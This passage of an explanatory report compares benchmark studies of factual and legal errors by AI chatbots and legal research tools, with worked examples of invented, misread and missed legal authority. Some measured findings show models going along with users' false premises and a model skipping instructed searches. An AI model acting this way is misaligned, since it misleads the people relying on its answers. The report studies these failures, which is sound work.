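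Google's researchers had a Gemini model mark the answers and write some of the questions, which could favour Gemini. Their filtering worked against Gemini, because they dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search and, of the human-written questions, kept only those that an earlier Gemini had failed even with search.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private (Google DeepMind, 2025). In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in the search part, with 85.56%. That is less than two points above Gemini 3 Pro's score at launch, which had a margin of error of 1.6 points. All three companies have released stronger models since, so these scores are weak evidence of which one is ahead now.

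### Answering more or erring less

Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 on both counts, with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 involves a trade. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini gave 106 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention scores nothing, the two models tie when

838 − 118c = 732 − 99c

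which gives c ≈ 5.6. A user for whom one wrong answer does more harm than about six right answers do good should prefer Opus. FACTS ranks models by accuracy, which sets c at zero, and AA-Omniscience's net score sets it at 1. Gemini 3 Pro would come out ahead of Opus 4.5 under both.

This trade-off arises from how certain a model must be before it answers. If it answers only when nearly certain, it withholds some answers that would have been right. As that threshold falls, a larger share of each additional batch of answers is wrong. On SimpleQA without the web, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model's accuracy was 2 points lower, but its error rate was 49 points lower. If the two models differ mainly in how readily they answer, only about one in 25 of o4-mini's additional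 answers was right.

Even so, a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. Cheng and colleagues found a milder case in the closed-book part of FACTS, where o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%) because it almost never declined to answer. But o3 also got about 41% of the questions wrong, compared with 31% for GPT-5.

Search makes the trade less severe because the model has to guess less often. In the closed-book part, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and Opus 4.5 answered 30.5%, a gap of 46 points. In the search part, the gap was 11 points. The two parts use different questions, so the scores don't show how much search helps either model, but each gap compares the two models on the same questions. Web access appears to make up for much of what a model failed to learn. GPT-5 mini answered 16% correctly in the closed-book part and 67.9%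 with search, where it gave fewer wrong answers than the full GPT-5.

### Does more reasoning help?

Fan and colleagues varied how long two models reasoned before answering HALLUHARD's legal questions, with search off. Each comparison used the same model, opening questions and judge.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims that failed | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
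| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning reasoning on. Going from no reasoning to low effort cut the error rate by 17.6 points, out of a total drop of 20.7 points from no reasoning to high effort. The error rate was 4.7 points higher at medium effort than at low effort, but this may be chance. The margin of error would be 3.4 points if the claims were independent, but it is probably wider because the claims come from only 100 conversations at each setting, and claims from the same conversation tend to fail together.

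Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every reasoning setting tested, so reasoning beyond the low setting did not help it. Fan and colleagues didn't test it with reasoning off, so going from no reasoning to the low setting may have helped it, as it did GPT-5.2.

More reasoning can fail to lower the error rate partly because it leads models to write longer and more detailed answers. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the number of different sources cited grew by 42% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Opus. Adding claims that are as reliable as the others leaves the claim-level rate unchanged, but adding riskier ones pushes it up, and section numbers, dates and details of a court's reasoning are usually riskier. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, four of them wrong. With more reasoning, the model corrects two of the errors but adds five detailed claims, three of them wrong. The rate falls from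 40% to 33%, but the number of wrong claims rises from four to five.

Similarly, Opus had more failed claims at high effort than at low effort, even though its error rate fell slightly. Multiplying each rate by the number of claims checked gives about 547 failed claims at low effort and 651 at high effort. The true increase was probably larger, because the researchers checked at most five claims per answer, regardless of length. GPT-5.2's error rate fell enough to outweigh its longer answers, so its failed claims dropped from about 588 with no reasoning to 380 at high effort.

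Legal questions may also suit reasoning better than most. At the default setting, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate by 12.9 points on legal questions, 4.6 on programming and 4.1 on research questions, while the rate on medical guidelines rose by 1.3 points. Many of the legal questions come from bar exams, where a model can reason from a familiar rule to a conclusion, but reasoning can't supply the contents of a medical guideline that the model never learned.

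Reasoning can help a model abstain from questions it can't answer correctly. On Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure artworks and papers, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning, and the company's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one on HALLUHARD as a whole. The effect depends on how the developer trained the model to reason, so a chatbot labeled "thinking" won't necessarily make fewer errors.

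### When each chatbot uses its own search tool

FACTS measures the model separately from its company's search tool, but people use the two together. Suzgun and colleagues tested six such combinations on the same questions at the same time. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also generated the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little.

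GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5, though it had beaten both on FACTS with Brave as the search engine. Grok 4 had one of the lowest scores with search off and one of the highest with search on. The two benchmarks use different questions, but both results suggest that the search tool has a large effect on which chatbot is most accurate.

These accuracies would be lower without the multiple-choice options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the six models the same questions with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, so the error rate more than doubled. The ranking of the models didn't change.

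Three models, one of which (Gemini 3 Pro) was among the six tested, then sorted all 1,497 errors by cause, and the researchers took the majority verdict:

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Found a relevant page with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% | 1.1% |
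| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Misread the right page | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The first row is the source of the claim that retrieval failures cause 38.8% of errors. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not of searches. Retrieval failures led to a wrong answer on fewer than one question in twenty. The exact shares are uncertain because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and in 9.4% of cases no two of them agreed.

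Failed searches were most common for small local stories and little-known names. In the second category, which Suzgun and colleagues call "smart wrong", the model finds a page on the right subject and reports it faithfully, but the page gives a different detail. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, models answered 10–12%, the figure in English-language maritime reports, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. Other models found a country's crude oil imports when the question was about its total imports. A user who clicked on the cited link would find the figure there.

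Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. The researchers scored answers against the BBC article, which had rounded the length of the border between India and Bangladesh to 2,500 miles, so they marked down a model that gave the standard figure of 4,096 km.

The models rarely misread the right page. This seems to conflict with the studies of deep research, where Hirsch and colleagues traced most errors to the final writing. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Each news question needs one detail, so a model that finds the right page has almost finished, whereas a report requires it to combine many pages, and it can make mistakes doing so even after finding the right ones.

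Reasoning sometimes made answers worse. Gemini 3 Pro overrode what it had retrieved in 21% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. Some models also "corrected" a figure in an article by rounding it, for example changing 35.76 km to 40 km.

### Languages and sources

Every model was least accurate on the questions in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their search tools often led them to English pages. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most for Hindi questions, at 3.1% of citations. Search also helped less in Hindi, adding as little as 15 points to GPT-5's accuracy.

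Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English results. The BBC's Hindi service also runs more local, transport and education stories, which models did worse on in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The sources also differed by company. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini never cited it. The BBC restricts automated access to its pages and has threatened AI companies with legal action, so these figures may reflect which companies comply with the restrictions more than which have better search. Lack of access to the BBC can't be the main reason for GPT-5's errors, since Claude answered 90% of the questions correctly using other outlets.

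File formats can also restrict access. Models couldn't open PDFs in HALLUHARD, which probably put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because of its normally useful tendency to favor original research papers.

### Choosing not to search, and trusting the question

A model can also skip the search. In the news test, Gemini 3 Pro gave no source for 15% of its answers, although the prompt told it to cite any it had consulted, so it may have answered some from memory. If a model skips the search on a share u of questions, chosen at random, then

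error rate = u × (error rate without search) + (1 − u) × (error rate with search)

At Grok 4's error rates on the US and Canadian questions, skipping one search in ten would raise the overall error rate from 3.2% to 7.8%. A model that skipped searches only for questions it could answer correctly without them would make no additional errors. The increase therefore depends on how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge, an ability that AA-Omniscience is meant to measure with search turned off.

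Models with search can answer wrongly when a question contains a false detail. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events. One question was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people and left six survivors. The altered version applied the description of the dead to the survivors. Models could choose from six answers, one of which was that there was too little information to answer. The four models tested scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46%, and GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than chance.

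Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Sonnet 4.5 spotted it in 78% of cases but often still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 spotted it in only 59% but scored highest, because its searches often found the real facts. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead and used only 100 per model, so the scores don't measure how often users' ordinary mistakes cause errors. However, they show that a chatbot's accuracy on well-formed questions doesn't reliably predict how it handles questions with a misremembered detail.

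### One agent or several

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 systems, some using a single agent and others dividing the work among several, on 100 research tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded the reports from 0 to 100. The published scores average 71 for the multi-agent systems and 65 for the single-agent ones. But two of the four multi-agent systems ran on GPT-5, while the single-agent group included older models such as GPT-4.1, so stronger models may explain the difference.

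Comparing only the systems that ran on GPT-5 holds the model fixed:

| System | Presentation | Internal consistency | Coverage of the task | Claims linked to a source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, with search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Deerflow+ (multi-agent) | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Open Deep Research (multi-agent) | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |

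On average, adding agents made almost no difference. The multi-agent systems gave sources for more of their claims but left out much more of what the task required. Wang and colleagues attribute the omissions to limited memory. Several agents can together retrieve thousands of pages, far more than a model can take in at once, and the system loses relevant material when it condenses them.

None of these four scores measures whether claims are true or whether the linked sources support them. Wang and colleagues did check the citations of three leading systems on two kinds of task, counting dead links, links to irrelevant pages, and sources that didn't support the claim beside them. GPT-5 alone averaged 19.2 citation errors per report on tasks that required gathering facts from many places and 65.0 on market analyses, while Open Deep Research averaged 29.9 and 91.9. These are counts rather than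 rates, and a system that cites sources for more of its claims has more citations to get wrong, so Open Deep Research's individual citations may have been no less reliable. The kind of task made a bigger difference than the number of agents. GPT-5 alone, using the same search tool for both, made on average more than three times as many citation errors in a market analysis as in a fact-gathering report.

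## How do misread statutes and missed cases differ from invented citations?

An invented case is the easiest legal error to catch, because a search for its name in a legal database finds nothing. Most other errors involve real law. A model may cite a real case for something the court never decided, misread a statute, rely on a case that a higher court has since overruled, or miss the case that settles the question. Checking for these errors takes longer and requires some legal knowledge. A missed case is the hardest to catch, because every statement and citation in the answer may be correct.

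### One deadline, four wrong answers

Suppose that a passenger falls on a city-run ferry on March 1, 2025, and that a doctor finds on April 10 that the fall cracked a bone in her back. She asks a chatbot with search for the last day on which she can file a claim. The answer depends on this imaginary law:

- Section 12(a) of the Ferry Passengers Act gives an injured passenger two years to file after the claim arises.
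- Section 12(b) shortens this to 180 days if a public body runs the ferry.
- In *Dunne* (2022), the state's supreme court ruled that a claim arises on the day of the accident, even if a doctor finds the injury later. It overruled *Orr* (2011), in which a lower court had counted from the diagnosis.

The correct date is August 28, 2025, which is 180 days after the accident. The chatbot could go wrong in at least four ways:

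| Error | What the chatbot answers | Deadline it gives | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Under *Hale v. City Ferries* (2019), the 180-day limit doesn't apply to cities | March 1, 2027 | *Hale* doesn't exist |
| Misread statute | Section 12(a) gives an injured passenger two years | March 1, 2027 | The answer drops the exception in section 12(b) |
| Overruled authority | Section 12(b) allows 180 days, which *Orr* counts from the diagnosis | October 7, 2025 | *Dunne* overruled *Orr* |
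| Missed case | Section 12(b) allows 180 days after the claim arises, and the Act doesn't say whether that means the accident or the diagnosis | August 28 or October 7, 2025 | *Dunne* settles the point |

Inventing *Hale* leads to the same wrong date as misreading the statute by dropping its exception. The invented case therefore does no more harm than the misread statute, and the passenger is more likely to catch it. The answer that relies on *Orr* describes that case accurately. The answer that misses *Dunne* makes no false statement, but it leaves the passenger thinking that October 7 might be in time.

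A program that checks whether citations exist would flag only *Hale*. The judge in HALLUHARD also reads the cited source, but it could pass the other three answers because each describes its source correctly. Fan and colleagues' instructions for legal claims don't tell the judge to check whether a later court has overruled an authority. The judge also receives only cited claims, so it won't check the deadline if the chatbot states it in a separate sentence without a citation.

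### Where each error comes from and how to catch it

The times in this table are rough estimates for a lawyer with access to a legal database. For comparison, the students who checked claims about research papers for Fan and colleagues took up to about five minutes per claim.

| Error | How it arises when a model searches | Check that exposes it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The search finds nothing suitable, and the model writes a citation from memory | Look up the name and citation | 1 minute |
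| Real case, wrong holding | The model mistakes one side's argument, or a ruling under appeal, for the court's decision | Read the part of the judgment that decides the point | 5–30 minutes |
| Misread statute | The search tool returns one subsection without its exceptions, or an old version | Read the whole current section, its definitions and its amendment dates | 5–20 minutes |
| Overruled authority | The old judgment matches the query and says nothing about later rulings | Look up the case in a citator, then read any later case it flags | 1–15 minutes |
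| Missed controlling case | The case uses different words from the query, or the model stops searching too early | Research the question afresh | 10 minutes to several hours |

A citator is a service that lists the later cases that mention a judgment and warns if one of them overruled it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report examples of these errors from their spring 2024 tests of legal research tools. The tools searched databases of real legal documents, which made them less likely to invent a case, but they could still invent what a document contained. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, which it said made certain filing deadlines jurisdictional,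 meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim. The tool seems to have taken this idea from a 1996 court decision it had retrieved and presented that court's opinion as the text of a rule.

Holdings are easy to get wrong because a judgment also sets out what each side argued and what lower courts decided. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker. In another answer, it said the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a restriction on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, but that was the trial court's view, which the court in *Doo* reversed. A reader who searched the judgments for the relevant words would find them, but would have to read further to see whose view they described.

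In statutes and rules, a single condition can decide the outcome. The US federal rules of evidence allow courts to hear a dying person's statement about the cause of death only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, generated an answer in which the rule was common in homicide cases but could in theory apply to any case. A reader who opened the rule would see the limit in its first few words, but someone who trusted the answer might not look.

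A citator can warn users about an overruled case only if the answer cites it. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It linked to a different case that described the old test but was still valid, so a citator would have shown no warning. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any that Westlaw's own citator has flagged. If so, this filtering removes the citation users would need to discover the error.

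Finding the controlling case can require legal analysis before the search begins. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence. A lawyer can sometimes find a missed case quickly by listing every case that cites the statute, which would turn up *Dunne* in the ferry example. If the controlling case doesn't cite the statute, there is no comparable shortcut, and a lawyer who doesn't find a case can't be sure that none exists.

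### What legal research tools got wrong in 2024

Magesh and colleagues published their 202 questions before testing the tools, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand, using these definitions:

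- Incorrect: the answer contains any false statement.
- Misgrounded: the answer is correct, but a key claim cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply.
- Incomplete: the tool refuses, doesn't address the question, or gives a correct answer without citing sources for its key claims.
- Accurate: the answer is correct and its key claims have valid citations.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

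| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

GPT-4, which answered without looking anything up, hallucinated more often than any of the three, so its rate was above a third. With 202 questions, the margins of error are about five to seven percentage points. A grader who hadn't seen the original grades agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

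At the time, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That claim was defensible only if "hallucination" means a link to a nonexistent document. Under the broader definition, about one in six of its tool's answers was a hallucination.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and about 50% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made independent errors at its usual rate per word, about 31% would contain a hallucination. By this estimate, length explains less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

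Magesh and colleagues also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. An answer could have more than one cause:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used an authority that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
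| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of hallucinated answers, and Westlaw had twice as many of those as Lexis+ AI. As a share of all questions, poor searches contributed to errors on about 8% for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while faulty reasoning contributed to errors on about 5% and 20%. Nearly all of the gap between the two tools therefore came from how they used what they had found. A stronger language model would probably have helped Westlaw more, while Lexis+ AI also needed better searches.

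These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the study, and Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so even then the rates didn't measure how often lawyers met errors in everyday use. The types of error are less dated, because a judgment still contains both sides' arguments, and the text of an old case still doesn't show that a later one overruled it.

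### Why search helps less with legal questions

Fan and colleagues took most of HALLUHARD's legal questions from the set by Magesh and colleagues. On the legal questions, search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate only from 44.8% to 33.0% and left GPT-5.2 Thinking's at about a third. On questions about medical guidelines, search lowered Claude's rate by 56 percentage points and GPT's by 25.

Search improved legal answers less partly because the models already knew more law. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on about 75% of claims about research papers and medical guidelines, more than twice its legal rate. Well-known American cases and legal rules appear on many websites, so models can learn much about them in training. Opus's legal answers also started out better, so they improved less with search, which brought its failure rates to similar levels in all three fields, 33% in law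 and just under 30% in research and medicine.

That can't fully explain why GPT-5.2 Thinking didn't improve at all, since a third of its legal claims were failing. Many of the questions require applying a rule to a set of facts. In one, a mechanic on trial for assault told someone the night before the crime that he was about to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the model must decide whether the court may hear testimony about that statement. A search can find the rule on statements of intention, but it won't find a web page that applies the rule to this mechanic.

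Search may also replace some errors with others. The prompt asks for legal citations precise to the page or paragraph, and the judge marks them strictly. A model that finds a law firm's summary of a case may cite the case itself without having read it, and then get the page number or the court's reasoning wrong. A closed-book answer that names only the case and its main rule would contain fewer details that could be wrong.

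The web is also a poorer source than a legal database for some questions. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional tasks, provides evidence for this. It compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions typical of private practice. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The four products answered the questions in July 2025. Practicing lawyers also answered them, using any research tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

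ChatGPT, which searched the web, scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the legal products' average. It scored 6 points below their average for citing the right authorities, and its citations were better than theirs only on questions that needed the most recent information. Free websites therefore seem to have been good enough for finding the right answer but less good for finding the best authority for it. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, so the test left out part of the work of finding the right law.

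These scores average the 0 to 3 points that graders gave each answer for accuracy, so they aren't error rates. An answer earned 2 points if it reached the right conclusion but contained small errors or omissions. A product would score 80% if 80% of its answers earned full marks and the rest earned nothing, or if 40% earned full marks and the other 60% earned 2 points. A lawyer would have to check the answers quite differently in those two cases.

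The lawyers scored 69% overall, below the AI products' 74–78%, but fewer of their answers scored zero. The products did much worse on a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized that the terms referred to securities and earned full marks. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question and searched the wrong body of law, where they might well have found real statutes and described them correctly.

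The results don't include the market leaders, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an article on the site Legal Technology. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the remaining products may be stronger than a random selection would be.

### Right answers based on wrong law

A model can misread the law and still reach the right conclusion, especially in a multiple-choice exam. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in agents' work on 3,414 questions and tasks about Chinese law. They had a model read each agent's whole run, including its searches and reasoning, and check for 27 types of error. Nineteen types concern the law, such as citing an article that doesn't exist, citing the wrong paragraph, overlooking an exception or giving the wrong deadline. The other eight concern the agent's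 conduct, such as misreading a tool's output or forgetting what the user asked.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent software. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, made at least one error in 89.0% of runs and at least one legal error in 87.9%. Lack of access to the law can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had a tool that returned the exact text of any article it named. On questions with a fixed answer, agents made at least one legal error in an average of 68% of the runs that ended in the right answer, with a range of 61% to 78% across the combinations.

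The researchers' choice of questions raises these figures. They kept a question with a fixed answer only if six models each failed it in all four attempts. The six were mostly small or older models, so newer ones could answer some of the remaining questions, but the filter removed the ordinary questions on which agents make few mistakes.

Filtering an exam for difficult questions has a particularly strong effect on the share of right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Suppose a model takes an exam of 1,000 questions with four options each. It answers 900 correctly with sound reasoning, misunderstands the other 100, and gets 25 of those right by luck. Fewer than 3% of its right answers then rest on wrong reasoning. If a filter keeps the 100 difficult questions and only 10 of the others, the same model gets 35 right, 25 of them by luck, and the share rises to 71%.

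The filter can't explain the errors on open-ended tasks, which make up 45% of the set, because the researchers kept those tasks for their quality, not because models had failed them. Agents still made legal errors in nearly every run that involved analyzing a case or a court decision. Those answers are long, and a run counts as having an error if it contains even one. On questions about legal knowledge, which have shorter answers, agents made legal errors in 82% of runs.

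Looking for many types of error also gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. If 15 of the legal error types applied to a question and the judge wrongly flagged each one 5% of the time, independently, it would find at least one error in 54% of flawless runs. A false-alarm rate of 5% is possible, because the judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of its decisions. False alarms at that rate could account for much of the 68%, but not for all the errors in the test, because the judge flagged 28% of the applicable legal error types in an average run by the best agent.

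Certain errors occur together. Agents that gave a wrong deadline also gave a wrong route of appeal 2.8 times as often as chance would predict, so someone who finds a wrong deadline in an answer has reason to check the instructions on where and how to file.

Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to countries such as the United States, where courts must follow earlier decisions of higher courts. Their list of error types does not include confusing a binding precedent with one that a court may ignore, or failing to find a precedent.

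### Measuring what an answer leaves out

A claim-level error rate doesn't count omissions. Omissions can even lower it, because a model that leaves out difficult exceptions and recent cases makes fewer statements that could be wrong.

Magesh and colleagues read whole answers, but they counted an incomplete answer as correct if everything it said was true, so their graders could catch an omission only if it made a statement false. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land without mentioning that the state's supreme court had struck the law down in the case the tool cited. The graders counted that as a hallucination because the answer presented the law as valid. If the tool had correctly discussed another camping law and left this one out, the answer could have passed.

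To detect omissions, a test needs a list of what the answer should contain. Zhou and colleagues gave their judge a checklist for each question. A model drafted the checklists from the correct answers, and experts corrected them. The judge counted a missing exception as an error only if it affected the outcome.

Vals AI comes closer to measuring missed authority. To earn full marks for authority, an answer had to include the citations in the reference answer. But an answer could get 2 of the 3 points whether it cited a lower court when a higher court had also ruled or cited law that had since been amended. A product's average score therefore doesn't show how often it missed the controlling authority.

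The scoring also shows how often people leave things out. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, has power over nonprofit organizations. It generally doesn't, with some exceptions. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%, while the lawyers gave a shorter answer without them and scored 18%. A test that measured omissions only in AI answers could make a common human failing look like a flaw in the technology.

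Vals AI's more recent legal tests measure other skills. In October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 88.56% on a set of legal reasoning tasks. Most of these tasks supply the text to analyze, so a model can score well and still be poor at finding cases. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* describes a November 2026 test of 23 models on everyday legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. Checking only for false statements wouldn't reveal that gap.

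A test for missed authority could use this measure:

missed-authority rate = required points of law without an adequate authority ÷ all required points of law

The ferry question requires authority for two points of law: section 12(b) for the 180-day limit, and *Dunne* for the date from which the limit runs. The answer that misses *Dunne* has a claim-level error rate of 0% but a missed-authority rate of 50%. The test would count points of law rather than particular cases because, for some questions, several cases would do equally well. It would also have to count irrelevant citations, since otherwise a model could score well by citing every case it found.

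Listing the relevant authorities takes the most work, because the people who do it can miss cases too. If two lawyers research a question separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 8 relevant authorities and the other finds 9, with 6 in common. The second lawyer found 6 of the first lawyer's 8, or 75%. If she found the same share of all the relevant authorities, there are 12 in total. The two lawyers found 11 between them, so they probably both missed one. The true number is probably higher, because lawyers tend to miss the same obscure cases.

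Researchers would also need the agent's search records. If *Dunne* never appeared in the search results, the agent needs better queries or a better database. If the agent retrieved *Dunne* but left it out, the problem is in how it reads or writes.

The list also needs a date, because the law changes. One of Vals AI's questions asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, correct as of March 2025, was Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado's law would end on July 1. Vals AI collected the answers in July, when only two of the three laws were still in force. ChatGPT's answer listed two states. A grader using only the March list would have marked it as incomplete.

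## Why do some users rarely notice errors while others see them often?

The number of errors a user notices depends on how many questions they ask, how often the answers are wrong, and how likely they are to spot a wrong answer:

errors noticed = questions asked × error rate × chance of noticing an error

The table compares two users who each ask 200 questions. The inputs are illustrative, and each wrong answer counts as one error.

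| User | Answers that are wrong | Chance of noticing each | Errors met | Errors noticed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 3% | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Specialist | 30% | 70% | 60 | 42 | 18 |

The specialist notices 70 times as many errors as the casual user, because the specialist's answers are wrong ten times as often and the specialist is seven times as likely to notice a given error. The casual user has a 55% chance of noticing no errors. The specialist still misses 18 errors, three times as many as the casual user encounters in total.

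The chances of noticing an error are guesses, but both error rates are within the range researchers have measured. OpenAI's judge found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's everyday answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 with search had an average failure rate of 30% on HALLUHARD's much harder questions.

A user who notices no errors in 200 answers can be about 95% confident that, over the long run, they would notice errors in fewer than 1.5% of answers. If they notice only one in ten of the errors they encounter, up to 15% of answers could still be wrong. Users can also mistake correct answers for wrong ones. If the casual user did this with 1% of correct answers, they would report about two errors that weren't there, more than three times the number of real errors they noticed.

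### What changes the error rate

People who say they see errors "often" may mean a large number of errors or a large share of answers. At the casual user's rates, someone who asks 2,000 questions notices six errors, while someone who asks 20 will probably notice none.

How often users see errors depends heavily on the topic and the model. Models do worst on subjects that are real but obscure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, about 23 of 200 everyday answers from the fast model would have contained a major error, compared with about 10 of 200 from the reasoning model. In *Bogus info from ChatGPT*, a 2026 thread on the Straight Dope message board, one contributor points out that companies sell very different models under a single brand name. People who have only used the free version may not know that another version of "Gemini" or "Copilot" would answer differently.

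Search can matter even more. At the rates Suzgun and colleagues measured, Grok 4 would get about 6 of 200 questions about the day's news wrong with search and 98 without it.

Someone who requests a few long reports can also encounter more errors than someone who asks ten times as many quick questions, because each report contains many more claims. If 1% of claims are wrong, 20 reports with 100 claims each contain about 20 wrong claims, while 200 short answers with 7 claims each contain about 14.

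### What changes the chance of noticing

A user can notice an error because they already know the right answer or because they check. The chance is

k + (1 − k) × v × e

where k is the chance that the user already knows, v is the chance that they check an answer they don't know to be wrong, and e is the chance that the check exposes the error. A casual user who would recognize 4% of errors, checks 10% of the rest and exposes 60% of those notices about 10% in total. A specialist who recognizes 40%, checks 70% of the rest and exposes 70% of those notices about 69%.

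Expertise raises all three. In the Straight Dope thread, one user asked Copilot how long a signal takes to reach the Voyager space probes and got 86 minutes, when the answer is about a day. Anyone who knows roughly how far away the probes are will see that this is much too short, but it looks plausible to everyone else. Another user enjoyed ChatGPT's descriptions of neighborhoods in Olympia, Washington, until it drew a map with an inlet on the wrong side of the city. The user then doubted the descriptions too, despite having noticed nothing wrong with them.

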